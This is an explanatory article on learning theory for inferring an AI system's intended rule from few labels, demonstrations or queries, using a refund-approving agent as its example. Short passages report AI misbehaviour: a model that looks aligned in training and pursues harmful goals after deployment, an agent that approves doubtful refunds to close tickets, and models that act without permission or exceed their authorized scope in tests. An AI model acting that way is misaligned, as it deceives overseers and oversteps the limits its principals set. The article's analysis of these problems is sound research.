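# Inferring an AI system's intended specification from few labelled examples or feedback

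## Why a few examples fit many rules

Specification inference is the task of working out which rule people want an AI system to follow from a limited record of what they approved, did, preferred or corrected. This rule, called the *intended specification*, is the standard of acceptable behaviour that the people responsible for the system have in mind, whether or not anyone has written it down. Many results on the subject come from learning theory, the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies how much data a learner needs to reach a given accuracy.

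People fall back on examples because complete rules are hard to write. *Specifications for Humans, Agents, and Tooling* (2026) notes that strong enough logical constraints on software would in theory make examples redundant, but a few test cases often convey a developer's intent more concisely and remove ambiguity. What people do write down leaves a lot out. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) found that a reader could infer only 23.3% of the individual requirements in its evaluation tasks from the user's request alone. The rest required reading the surrounding context. People may also misstate their own rule. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) distinguishes the specification a person intends, the one they state and the one an algorithm infers from their demonstrations. Its user study was built around the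 hypothesis that the stated specification would not match the demonstrations.

A few examples are usually consistent with many rules. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a paper on learning from very few demonstrations, showed its survey participants a practice video in which a blue box leaves the top-right corner and a red circle takes its place. The instructions listed five possible explanations: move the red circle to that corner, move the red objects there, move the circles there, move all the objects there, or move all the objects to the top. The video fits all five, but they differ on whether and where to move a red square.

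### The refund agent

An AI agent that approves or refuses refund requests for an online shop might receive only 30 yes/no attributes of each request, such as whether the customer opened the package, whether the item arrived damaged, and whether the purchase is less than 30 days old. The agent can't distinguish between requests with the same 30 answers, so for the agent there are 2^30, or 1,073,741,824, kinds of request. A rule assigns "approve" or "refuse" to every kind, so there are 2^(2^30) possible rules, a number with about 323 million digits.

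The shop's owner has one of these rules in mind. (A real owner has never thought about most of the billion kinds. The example assumes that the owner would have a firm verdict on any of them if somebody asked.)

The owner can supply evidence in several forms. A *label* is a verdict on a given request, such as "refuse this one". A *demonstration* is an example of acceptable behaviour with no label on the alternatives, such as a log of how a trusted clerk handled last week's requests. A *comparison* is a judgement that one of two behaviours is better, for example that offering store credit is better than refusing outright. A *correction* changes something the agent has done or is about to do, as when the owner reverses a refund. An *explanation* adds a reason, such as "refused, because the customer had worn the shoes".

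*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, language and switching a robot off in one mathematical form. In each case, a person chooses from a set of options. People tend to choose options that score higher under their *reward function*, which gives each behaviour in each situation a numerical score, so their choices are evidence about that function. The set of options depends on the type of feedback. A comparison offers two behaviours, while a demonstration offers every behaviour available. Labels are simpler than these types of feedback, and they are enough to show why a few examples fit many rules.

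### When every rule is allowed

Suppose the owner has labelled 20 different kinds of request and made no mistakes. The candidate rules that agree with every example so far form the *version space*. Each label halves the version space, so 20 labels shrink it by a factor of about a million, but 2^1,073,741,804 rules still remain.

For any kind of request outside those 20, each surviving rule has a partner that gives the opposite verdict on that kind and the same verdict on every other kind. The partner also fits all 20 labels, so exactly half of the surviving rules approve the new request and half refuse it. The same is true after any number of labels. After a billion, the surviving rules still split evenly on each of the 73,741,824 kinds left unlabelled. Vidal concludes in *Unbiased Learner* that a learner that keeps track of the whole version space cannot generalize beyond the examples it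 has observed, so teaching it the rule requires presenting every case.

A learner could instead just pick one of the surviving rules and go with it. On average this gains nothing. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, work through a version small enough to write out, with bowls of oatmeal in place of refunds. Three yes/no attributes give 8 kinds of bowl and 256 rules for which bowls are tasty. Labels on six kinds leave four rules standing. Put back into refund terms, with a learner that has picked the rule "refuse request 7, approve request 8", the position is this:

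| Surviving rule | Request 7 | Request 8 | Learner's error on the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | refuse | refuse | 1/2 |
| B | refuse | approve | 0 |
| C | approve | refuse | 1 |
| D | approve | approve | 1/2 |

The average error is 1/2, the same as tossing a coin. Any other pick reorders the last column and leaves the average alone.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, gave the general statement, one of the no-free-lunch theorems. Loosely, for any two learning algorithms A and B, the number of target rules on which A makes fewer errors than B outside the training set equals the number on which B makes fewer than A. This holds even when A is cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing between learners by testing each on held-out data, and B is "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the learner with the worst held-out score.

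This result implies less than the slogan "all algorithms are equivalent" suggests, because it depends on an average that gives every rule equal weight. A *prior* is a set of weights on the candidate rules before the learner sees any example, and equal weights on all 2^(2^30) rules are a very peculiar prior. They amount to assuming that the owner's verdicts on one kind of request, however many there are, carry no information about any other kind. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, building on earlier critics, describe this as an assumption that learning is impossible.

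Sterkenburg and Grünwald recount Wolpert's defence that he never claimed algorithms perform equally well in practice, only that anyone who uses a particular algorithm owes an argument that the world favours it. They answer that Wolpert owes an argument for the uniform weights and has not given one. That seems right, but their own weaker conclusion needs no averaging and still limits every learner that works from data alone. For any such learner, there is some situation in which it performs badly and another performs well.

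Without any assumption about the rule, an agent can still do well on cases it has already seen. Wolpert counts errors only on cases outside the training set, while most learning theorists count errors on all cases, including repeats. Suppose that 500 kinds of request make up 95% of the shop's traffic. An agent that has memorized the owner's verdicts on those 500 will err on at most 5% of requests, but it has no basis for judging the other billion or so kinds.

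### What an assumption about the rule does

To get from labelled requests to unlabelled ones, the agent needs some input besides the labels. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard algorithms explicitly take a *hypothesis class* as well as data. This class is the set of candidate rules that the learner considers. Suppose the agent considers only rules of the form "approve if and only if every condition on this list holds", where each condition fixes one attribute at yes or no. Each of the 30 attributes is then required to be yes, required to be no, or absent from the list, which makes 3^30 lists, about 206 trillion. That is far fewer than the 2^(2^30) rules possible without this restriction.

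Suppose the rule belongs to this class, and the owner approves two requests that differ only in whether the customer opened the package. This rules out every list with a condition on opened packages, so the agent can conclude that opening the package makes no difference to any request. Both requests in each of the 536,870,912 pairs that differ only in this way must therefore get the same label. If every rule were allowed, the same two labels would have settled only those two requests. This is why hundreds of examples can be enough for a structured rule, while the unrestricted problem required a billion.

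A problem is *realizable* when the intended rule is in the hypothesis class. If this assumption is false, an agent can reason validly from correct labels and still reach the wrong rule. Suppose the owner always approves damaged items, but approves undamaged items only if the package is unopened. No single list of conditions can express this rule. If both of the approved requests happened to concern damaged items, the agent will conclude that opening the package never matters and wrongly apply this to undamaged items.

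Nobody writes down a hypothesis class of this sort for a large neural network, but training still favours some rules over others. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that, much as in the refund example, infinitely many functions match the training data but diverge elsewhere, and that inductive biases determine which one a model learns. Those biases come from the optimizer, the architecture, the order of the training data and other engineering choices, most of which developers make for reasons that have little to do with how the model should handle refunds. In the worst case the agenda describes, a model behaves in training just as an aligned model would, then pursues harmful goals once deployed. Both models fit the training record equally well, so a developer cannot tell from that record alone which one has emerged.

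### Predicting, naming and behaving acceptably

"Learning the owner's rule" can mean several things, and results about one of them often fail to carry over to the others.

In the most modest sense, inferring the specification means predicting the owner's verdict on typical cases. With probability at least 1−δ, the agent should err on at most a fraction ε of requests drawn from the same stream as its examples. The guarantee is probabilistic because an unlucky draw of examples can mislead any learner. The number of examples needed is called the *sample complexity*. A stricter aim is to identify the exact rule, which requires ruling out every other candidate. Sometimes the owner only needs the agent to do something they would accept in each case, even if they would have done something else.

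An agent can predict almost perfectly without knowing exactly which rule is correct. *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning*, a post for AI safety researchers, describes a hypothesis class that contains one base rule and every rule that differs from it on exactly one kind of request. If all kinds are equally common, an agent that applies the base rule errs at most once in 1.07 billion requests on average, without needing any examples. To identify the exact rule, though, the agent may have to ask about nearly every kind, because each question tests only one variant. The post adds that a guarantee on the number of errors doesn't specify when they will occur, so one may fall on a pivotal decision. In the shop, for example, the single exception might be the request that sends the money to a stranger's account.

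Even unlimited data may not determine a specification exactly. A specification is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out, up to differences that do not matter for its use. Labels on all billion kinds of request identify the refund rule, because the full list of verdicts is the rule. Other kinds of evidence may remain consistent with several specifications, however much is collected.

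Behaving acceptably can be easier or harder than predicting the owner's decisions. If the owner would accept either a refund or store credit for a late parcel, the agent doesn't need to know which one the owner would have picked. It can also *abstain*, or decline to decide a case, usually to refer it to a person. But an agent that agrees with the owner in 99% of cases still behaves unacceptably if the remaining 1% includes the stranger's account.

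### Training a system and checking one

Developers can use an inferred specification to train or instruct a system, or to check one that is already running. The same examples may serve both purposes. *Specifications for Humans, Agents, and Tooling* describes a format that lets developers attach examples either as tests of finished software or as context for an AI agent that is writing it.

An agent in training must respond in some way to every request, so its rule has to cover cases that nobody labelled. A checker, however, can leave those cases undecided. *VIGIL* (2026), a paper on enforcing behavioural rules for AI agents, took this approach in its test data, counting a recorded run as a violation only if the record contained a concrete sequence of events that contradicted the stated specification. When sampling runs to serve as clean examples, it discarded those where the specification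 was ambiguous or the record lacked the evidence to judge. A refund auditor could likewise flag a decision only when every rule in the version space forbids it.

Checking an agent by its behaviour meets the same difficulty, because that behaviour is also a finite record that fits many explanations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned their effects on its patients exactly. Two different internal models of the world agree on everything an observer could see in that population. Then the patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Under the example's equations, the average benefit is now 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.2 for treatment 0 in one model, but 0.4 for treatment 1 and 0.8 for treatment 0 in the other. An AI with the first model would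 keep choosing treatment 1, while an AI with the second would switch, and the observer could not have predicted which would happen from any amount of earlier behaviour.

Bellot and colleagues also derive conditions under which past behaviour rules out some decisions in the new setting, provided that the AI is competent and picks the option that is best according to its model. Still, an audit that finds no problems is only limited evidence of how the AI will behave under *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases used for learning and the cases met in deployment.

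### Inferring a specification and obeying it

An agent may have learned the owner's rule correctly and still break it. For example, its training may have rewarded closing tickets, and approving a doubtful refund closes a ticket. More examples of the rule would not help this agent, because it has already learned the rule.

A system may fail to use what it can infer, even without any conflicting incentive. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, a model explicitly prompted to extract the requirements from its context recovered 94.4% of a held-out set, but it did not reliably use this ability in ordinary generation.

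The cause of a failure in the field is seldom clear. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reported that in these tests the model would proceed with a task without asking the user's permission and at times turn to external tools even if that might be unsafe. The model may have misunderstood what it was authorized to do, but a model that understood the limits and ignored them could have failed the same tests.

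Good results are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the preceding model, claims improvements in "understanding user intent" and cites a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. These figures measure whether the model stayed within scope. To separate understanding from compliance, a tester would have to ask the model where the limits are and separately observe what it does when a limit gets in the way.

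## How assumptions about the rule reduce the examples needed

If the shop's owner decides refunds by a list of conditions, the agent can learn a good approximation of that list from several hundred labelled requests. The calculation behind this number assumes realizability, correct labels, and labelled requests drawn independently and at random from the same stream that the agent will handle later.

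### Counting the candidate rules

*Understanding Machine Learning*, a standard textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), starts with how learning can fail. A rule is bad if it disagrees with the owner on more than a fraction ε of the stream. If a bad rule happens to match every label so far, the agent may adopt it, because none of those labels contradict it.

A bad rule matches the owner's verdict on a random request with probability at most 1−ε. The probability that it matches all the verdicts on m independent requests is therefore at most (1−ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). At ε = 0.05, a bad rule has less than a 0.6% chance of matching all of 100 verdicts.

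That covers a single rule. The agent has many candidates, and with enough of them some bad rule may match by luck. The chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate chances (the *union bound*). So in a class of |H| rules, the chance that any bad one matches all m labels is at most |H|·e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and taking logarithms gives

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

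With that many examples, the agent can pick any rule in the version space. With probability at least 1−δ, its choice errs on at most a fraction ε of future requests.

| Rules the agent considers | Number of rules | Examples needed at ε = δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| All rules | 2^(2^30) | about 15 billion |
| Any list of conditions | 3^30 | about 719 |
| Lists of at most three conditions | 34,281 | 269 |

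The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rules in the class, so doubling the number of rules adds only about 14 examples at this accuracy. Raising confidence by cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 adds 78. Accuracy has a much larger effect, since lowering the error rate from 5% to 1% with δ unchanged multiplies the number of examples by five, from 719 to about 3,595.

The figure for all rules is 14 times the number of kinds of request that exist, partly because the union bound is loose. A tighter bound would still be impractically large, because an agent with no assumptions gets about half of the unlabelled kinds wrong. If all kinds are equally common, it needs labels on 90% of them to reach 5% error, and covering that many takes about 2.5 billion randomly drawn requests.

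### Preferring some rules without banning the rest

An agent that assumes the rule is a list of at most three conditions needs few examples to learn it, but it cannot learn the rule of an owner who has four conditions. If the agent instead uses a prior that favours short lists, it can still consider longer ones.

Suppose each rule h has a weight w(h), fixed before anyone sees a label, and the weights add up to at most 1. The calculation above gave every rule an equal share, δ/|H|, of the allowed chance of failure. We can instead give rule h the share δ·w(h). The shares still add up to at most δ, and a bad rule's chance of fitting all m examples is within its share once e^(−εm) ≤ δ·w(h). An agent that always picks the heaviest rule in its version space will pick one at least as heavy as the owner's, so it needs at most (ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, where w is the weight of the owner's rule.

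Description length is a convenient way to set the weights. Write each rule as a string of bits, in a code where no rule's string is the beginning of another's. Now toss a coin until the results spell out one of the strings. A string of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L), so the weights 2^(−L) cannot add up to more than 1. A rule that takes L bits to describe therefore costs

(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

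examples. For the refund agent, one such code spends five bits on the number of conditions and six on each condition: five to name the attribute, and one for "yes" or "no". A one-condition list takes 11 bits and about 212 examples. A three-condition list takes 23 bits and about 379, which is 110 more than if the owner had promised in advance to stop at three. Up to seven conditions, the code beats the flat figure of 719. Beyond that it does worse, and a list that fixes all 30 attributes needs about 2,625.

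*Occam's razor* (Blumer et al., 1987) showed that any fast method for finding a nearly shortest rule that fits the data is also a fast learning method. Board and Pitt (1990) proved a partial converse for classes in which adding a list of exceptions to a rule gives another rule in the class. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) strengthened the converse so that the length of the output no longer depends on δ, the allowed probability of failure. For such classes, being able to learn is roughly equivalent to being able to compress the labels.

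This guarantee holds for any description language chosen before seeing the data, but not for one invented after looking at the labels. It doesn't prove that simple rules are more likely to be true. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that somebody could choose a language in advance that describes a favoured rule in three bits and its rival in 100,000, and the guarantee would still hold.

Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, illustrates this with an arbitrary class of rules. He numbers all possible rules in some order and keeps only those whose number is m^(m^m) for a prime m no larger than the number of examples. Most of these rules are enormously long programs, but there are so few of them that any one fitting all the data is probably accurate. The proofs for short rules work because there are few short descriptions, so any equally small set chosen in advance does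 as well. Assuming that a refund policy is a short list therefore helps only if shop owners have short lists in mind. The proofs don't show that they do, but it is plausible for a policy that clerks have to remember.

### Measuring a class by what it can fit

Counting rules doesn't help when the class is infinite. Suppose the agent also saw each item's price, and the owner approved every refund below some cut-off. There are infinitely many possible cut-offs, but Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that ln(2/δ)/ε examples are enough, which is 74 at ε = δ = 0.05. The true cut-off lies between the most expensive approved item and the cheapest refused one, so the agent can err only on prices in that gap.

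The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how flexibly a class of rules can fit different labels. A class *shatters* a set of requests if every way of labelling them matches some rule in the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Price cut-offs have VC dimension 1, because no cut-off approves the more expensive of two items and refuses the cheaper one.

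Lists of conditions on 30 attributes have VC dimension 30. In one set of 30 requests, each request has "no" on a different attribute and "yes" on the other 29. A condition requiring "yes" on attribute 7 refuses only the request with "no" there. So for any subset of the 30 requests, some list refuses exactly that subset. No set of 31 requests allows this.

A learner with labels for part of a shattered set knows nothing about the labels of the rest, just as when every rule is allowed. This is why the VC dimension limits what any learner can do. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) gives the sharp sample complexity for a class of VC dimension d as (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, up to a constant factor in either direction.

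The constants make a large difference, though. Skalse (2023), in *VC Theory Overview*, gives a lower bound of (d−1)/(32ε) examples, below which the learner will fail on some rule and some stream of requests. For lists of conditions, this is 18 examples, compared with the upper bound of 719. Theory therefore establishes how the requirement grows with d and 1/ε but leaves the actual number for the shop uncertain by a factor of 40. For the class of all rules, d is 2^30 and the same formula gives 671 million examples, so the gap between structured and unstructured rules is far larger than the uncertainty in the constants.

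These are also worst-case figures. Skalse notes that neural networks have very large VC dimensions yet generalize from far less data than the bounds require. He considers this consistent with the bounds because they cover every function a network could represent, including perverse ones that never come up in practice. He suggests putting a prior on the functions and requiring success only on the likely ones.

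### When no rule in the class is perfect

In the calculations so far, a single mismatch eliminates a rule. If the owner's rule is outside the class, or some labels are wrong, every candidate rule may sometimes mismatch the labels, so the agent has to compare error rates instead. An error rate observed over m requests typically differs from the true one by an amount proportional to 1/√m, so telling rates apart to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² examples. The usual calculation for a finite class gives 2(ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples, or about 29,300 for lists of conditions, compared with 719 before. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a matching lower bound, again up to constants, so a better algorithm would not restore the faster rate in general.

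The guarantee also gets weaker, because it only keeps the error within ε of the best rule in the class. If the best available list errs on 8% of requests and ε is 5%, the agent may err on 13%.

A longer rule may fit the labels better and still be a worse choice. In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's description-length version, the agent minimizes the observed error plus a penalty, √((L + ln(2/δ))/2m). With 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.12 for the 23-bit list and 0.31 for the 185-bit list. The agent would prefer the short list even if its observed error were 19 percentage points higher.

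### Which structures help

Assuming the list is short helps because irrelevant attributes then add little to the number of examples needed. If the shop recorded 3,000 attributes of each request instead of 30, lists of at most three conditions would need about 546 examples instead of 269, while lists of any length would need about 66,000.

Sparse weights have the same advantage. A scoring rule gives each attribute a weight and approves a request when the total reaches a threshold. If only three attributes have nonzero weights, there are 4,060 ways to choose them and 104 distinct threshold rules for each choice. That makes at most 422,240 rules, so 319 examples suffice. This is 50 more than the short lists need, but it allows for rules like "approve if at least two of these three things are true".

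Small programs are a much broader class. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the description-length bound with a small extra term for not knowing the program's length in advance. For a ten-character program from a 128-character alphabet, its bound is about 1,136 examples at ε = δ = 0.05. The bound grows with program length. Allowing C++ programs of up to a billion bits, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give as an example of a reasonably mild restriction, is hardly a restriction for the refund agent, because a billion bits is nearly enough to store the owner's verdict on every kind of request. The bound for that class is about 14 billion examples.

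Structure can also come from related tasks. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first published in 2000) studied a learner that samples many tasks from one environment and looks for a hypothesis class that suits them all. Baxter's earlier paper from the 1990s, *Learning Model Bias* (available as Baxter, 2019), bounded the number of examples needed per task by O(a + b/n) when the learner handles n suitable tasks together. The tasks share the b term, while the a term applies to each task separately.

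The refund example shows where such a formula comes from. Suppose n shops each have their own list, and every list depends on the same five attributes, but nobody knows which five. There are 142,506 ways to choose the attributes and 243 lists for each choice. Applying the finite-class calculation to all the shops at once gives about 110 + 297/n examples per shop for an average error of at most 5%. One shop needs 407 examples, ten shops need 140 each, and a hundred need 113 each. The 110 examples are for learning a shop's own list, and most of the 297 shared among the shops are for finding the five attributes.

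An agent that already knows the five attributes can then learn a new shop's list from 170 examples. Baxter proved more generally that, under certain restrictions, a hypothesis class that performs well on enough training tasks also performs well on new tasks from the same environment. The result does not cover tasks from a different environment. If the new shop sells downloads and its owner cares whether the customer has already used the licence key, a sixth attribute decides refunds, and what the agent learned from shoe shops will mislead it. Pretraining a language model applies the same idea on a far larger scale, but without a clear definition of the environment.

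### Few examples, long search

Every bound so far assumes that the agent can find a rule that fits the labels. For the ten-character programs, a little over a thousand examples are enough, but there are about 1.2 × 10^21 candidate strings. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 37,000 years.

Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, avoids enumerating the possible rules but can need more examples as a result. Singhal and colleagues studied *parity* rules, where the label depends on whether an odd or even number of hidden attributes are "yes". With ten hidden attributes among 100, there are about 17 trillion such rules, yet the finite-class bound is only 670 examples. They proved that a simplified, low-precision form of gradient training needs a number of fresh examples that grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of possible parities,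 divided by 2^b, where b is the number of bits of precision.

Their experiments support this. They trained a small transformer, BLOOM-75M, on 100,000 examples of this ten-attribute parity. It fitted every training example but scored 50.7% on new ones, about the same as guessing. A learner that found the shortest program fitting the same data could have reached 99.5% accuracy, according to the program-length bound.

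This method of search fails on parity, but a programmer who suspected a parity could recover it from slightly more than 100 correct labels by solving linear equations. Other rules look hard to learn by any method. When Singhal and colleagues took the labels from the parity of SHA-256, a cryptographic function designed to look random, none of the methods they tried scored above 54%.

Using more examples can sometimes make the search easier. Suppose the owner has three lists and approves any request that satisfies at least one of them. The bound is about 2,037 examples, but finding three lists that fit the labels is NP-hard. Unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is wrong, no method can do it quickly as the number of attributes grows. Any such rule can also be written as a list of requirements that each offer up to three alternatives ("damaged, or unopened, or faulty"). The agent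 can easily fit a list of that form by starting with all 34,280 possible requirements and deleting each one that an approved request violates. But the bound for this larger class is about 475,000 examples, so the easier search is practical for an owner with a large archive of old decisions but not for one who has only an afternoon to label examples.

Good guesses about which programs are likely can also replace the search. Singhal and colleagues had a pretrained language model, GPT-5-Thinking with tools, propose up to five programs after seeing 100 examples, and used another 100 to choose among them. The chosen programs scored 100% on ten of 13 tasks, including the ten-attribute parity, but did no better than chance on SHA-256.

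### Nearly right and exactly right

All these guarantees are about how well a learner predicts. Skalse remarks that a learner can meet them without ever proposing the right rule, even with unlimited data.

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, argue that good average performance is the wrong goal for reasoning. Deduction leaves no room for mistaken steps. The developer of a general-purpose system also doesn't know which inputs its users will bring, so low average error on one stream of inputs is weak evidence of low error on the next. To do well on every possible stream, a system has to be right on every input. They therefore call for *exact learning*, a term from Dana Angluin's work in the 1980s, as the goal.

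Random examples can be a very inefficient way to identify the rule. The simplest case that György and colleagues give resembles the earlier base rule and its one-exception variants, but it has only two candidates, which are to refuse everything or to approve a single kind of request. Even then, telling them apart takes on the order of 2^30 examples if all kinds are equally common. Their general theorem covers any two rules that disagree on a fraction p of the stream. With fewer than 1/(2p) random examples, every learner has at least one rule in the class that it fails to identify with probability at least 1/4.

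The difficulty remains even when approvals are common. Suppose 15 of the attributes encode, in binary, the number of hours a customer has to return an item, and the other 15 encode the number of hours taken. One rule approves returns at or before the deadline, and the other approves only returns before it. Both are simple scoring rules that approve about half of all requests, and they disagree only when the two numbers are equal, which is true of one in 32,768 kinds of request. The theorem then requires at least 16,384 examples. A learner built to prefer one of the two rules could get that one right without any examples. György and colleagues rule this out for learners with certain symmetries, such as a standard network trained by gradient descent that treats all its inputs alike. They show that such a network needs exponentially many examples to learn this particular rule.

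The number of examples needed to identify the exact rule depends heavily on how similar the candidates are. Suppose all kinds of request are equally common. For lists of any length, the theorem's threshold is 537 million examples, because a list with 30 conditions may differ from one with 29 on a single kind of request. But any two different lists of at most three conditions disagree on at least an eighth of all kinds, so a wrong list errs often enough that 101 examples identify the exact one with 95% probability. The table gives a higher figure, 269, because it covers any stream of requests. In real traffic, some kinds of request are more common than others. If two short lists differ only on gift cards, and one request in 10,000 involves a gift card, the threshold rises to 5,000.

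Defenders of statistical learning can reasonably reply that current methods are working, and that training on more and more benchmarks may remove the embarrassing mistakes without a change of paradigm. György and colleagues describe this view themselves, and answer that even unlikely mistakes become unacceptable once systems have enough agency for one to be catastrophic. In their experiment on simple logic puzzles, a model trained on written-out reasoning steps scored 0.999 on puzzles from a generator it had not trained on, which is far better than without the steps but still not exact.

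Statistical learning can remain feasible even when the rule involves long chains of reasoning. Hanneke and colleagues studied systems that produce an answer one symbol at a time. When the training data show only the final answer, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to the number of steps. It doesn't grow with the number of steps if the data show every step and the class of single-step rules has finite VC dimension. The guarantee still covers only average error on a fixed stream.

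Some guarantees don't require a fixed stream. *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* describes online learning, in which even an adversary may choose the cases, and the learner is told the right answer after each decision. For a finite realizable class, the agent can follow the majority of its version space. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so an agent that considers lists of at most three conditions makes at most 15 mistakes in total. This guarantee requires the owner to check every decision.

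The case for exactness is strongest where a correct answer exists independently of the examples, as in arithmetic or logic. György and colleagues concede that when data alone define the solution, as in image recognition, no one can expect a system to generalize to every new input. A refund policy falls between these cases because its written conditions have exact consequences, but only the owner can say what they were meant to cover. Testing also can't establish that the agent has the exact rule. The programs that scored 100% for Singhal and colleagues were tested on 10,000 cases, and a perfect score on that many is still compatible with an error rate of about 0.03%, although someone can also check a program by reading it.

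Recovering a rule exactly from random requests takes many examples, largely because few of the requests land where the candidate rules disagree. György and colleagues prove that for any scoring rule on 30 attributes, at most 62 well-chosen labelled cases are enough for one standard learner to recover the rule exactly. This learner places the boundary as far as possible from the examples on both sides. Choosing the cases requires already knowing the rule.

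## How the choice of cases and the content of feedback matter

The shop's owner knows the rule and can pick instructive cases. The agent can also make up requests and ask about them, even though it doesn't know the rule. Either way, the agent needs far fewer labels than when it waits for customers to send informative requests.

### Waiting, asking and teaching

Suppose the owner approves a refund if the item is unworn, the purchase is less than 30 days old and the customer has a receipt. The other 27 attributes make no difference. If the agent is limited to rules that list at most three conditions, 269 random requests are enough to reach 5% error with 95% probability.

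Now suppose the agent starts with one approved request and may ask about altered copies of it. It numbers the attributes from 1 to 30, changes the first 16 and asks whether the owner approves the copy. If the owner refuses, at least one of those 16 matters, and the agent next changes only the first eight. If the owner approves, none of them matters, and the agent next changes the first 24. It keeps halving the range until it finds the first attribute that matters or learns that none does. This takes at most five questions, because there are 31 possible outcomes (one of the 30 attributes, or none). The agent then leaves that attribute unchanged and searches the later ones in the same way for the second condition, and then for the third. After at most 15 questions it knows the exact rule. No method can guarantee finding the rule in fewer than 13, because 4,526 lists of conditions fit one approved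 request and 12 yes/no answers can distinguish only 4,096.

A teacher who knows the rule needs five cases. Two are approved requests that agree on the three attributes that matter and differ on the other 27, which rules out every condition on those 27. The other three are refused requests that each change only one of the attributes that matter, which shows that all three conditions are necessary.

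| Who chooses the cases | Limit of three known | Any length possible | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random requests) | 269 | 719 | at most 5% error, with 95% probability |
| The agent, after one approved request | 15 | 16 | the exact rule |
| A teacher | 4 | 5 | the exact rule |

An agent that doesn't know the three-condition limit asks a 16th question, changing all 27 remaining attributes at once to check for a fourth condition. If the agent knows the limit, the teacher can leave out the second approval, because the three proven conditions are the most there can be.

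As before, only the exact rule is sure to stay accurate when the mix of requests changes. The count for questions leaves out the time needed to find an approved request. If all kinds of request are equally common, a three-condition list approves one in eight, so the agent would wait for about eight requests on average.

### Questions about cases and questions about rules

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) sets out the kinds of question a learner might ask. In a *membership query*, the learner asks for the verdict on one case, as the agent did above. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete rule, and the owner either confirms it or supplies a counterexample, which is a request that the rule gets wrong.

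An agent can use equivalence queries efficiently by proposing the rule that gives each request the majority verdict of its version space. For lists of at most three conditions, 15 proposals are enough, by the same halving argument that limited an agent's mistakes to 15. However, the majority rule may not itself be a list, and tracking every surviving rule is impractical for most large classes.

Few owners could look at a rule covering a billion kinds of request and confirm that it is right. Angluin's practical substitute is to test each proposed rule on random labelled requests and accept it if they reveal no error, although the guarantee is then no longer exact. At ε = δ = 0.05, the first proposal needs 74 such requests, and each later one needs about 14 more than the one before.

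Combining both kinds of query can also remove the search problem. For the earlier owner with three alternative lists, where fitting random labels was NP-hard, Angluin reports a method that uses both kinds of query to recover the rule exactly and quickly. The simplest case is when every condition requires a "yes":

1. The agent proposes refusing everything, and the owner replies with a request that deserves approval.
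2. The agent changes the "yes" answers in that request to "no", one at a time, and asks about each copy. It keeps a change whenever the owner still approves.
3. The "yes" answers that remain make up one of the lists. The agent adds this list to its proposal and asks again.

This takes at most four proposals and 90 questions about cases. With random examples, the bound for rules of this form is about 1,308 examples, which give only approximate accuracy.

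The agent's invented cases have to make sense to the person judging them. Angluin gives the example of a system learning to recognize tumours, which might have to produce simulated X-rays with exactly the features in question. In the shop, an altered copy might describe shoes that never arrived but that the customer has worn, and the owner couldn't sensibly judge that case.

### When asking gains nothing

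*Active learning* means letting the learner choose which cases a person labels. It works well when one label determines many others. For the owner who approves every refund below some price, the bound was 74 random examples. But an agent with 74 unlabelled requests can sort them by price and ask about the middle one. If the owner approves it, they would also approve all the cheaper ones. Seven verdicts chosen this way are enough to work out all 74 labels.

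Suppose the owner approves exactly one kind of request and refuses everything else. Each refusal rules out only one candidate. Angluin shows that in the worst case the learner must ask about all but one of the possible kinds, which is 1,073,741,823 questions for the refund agent. Adding equivalence queries doesn't help if every proposed rule must also approve exactly one kind.

Random examples work well here if approximate accuracy is enough, because the number needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. For the refund agent, the bound is about 476 examples. The agent will soon see the approved kind if it is common, and getting it wrong hardly affects the error rate if it is rare. Whether asking questions is better than waiting for random examples depends on the accuracy required as well as on the rule.

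A list of conditions that fixes all 30 attributes approves exactly one kind of request, and an agent could need a billion questions to find it. But if the owner gives the agent one approved request, the agent can work out any list by changing one attribute at a time and asking whether the request is still approved, which takes at most 30 questions. A rare exception, such as a request that sends money to a stranger's account, poses the same problem. The agent is unlikely to meet it by chance or think to ask about it, but an owner who knows about it can mention it.

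### What a teacher can and cannot shorten

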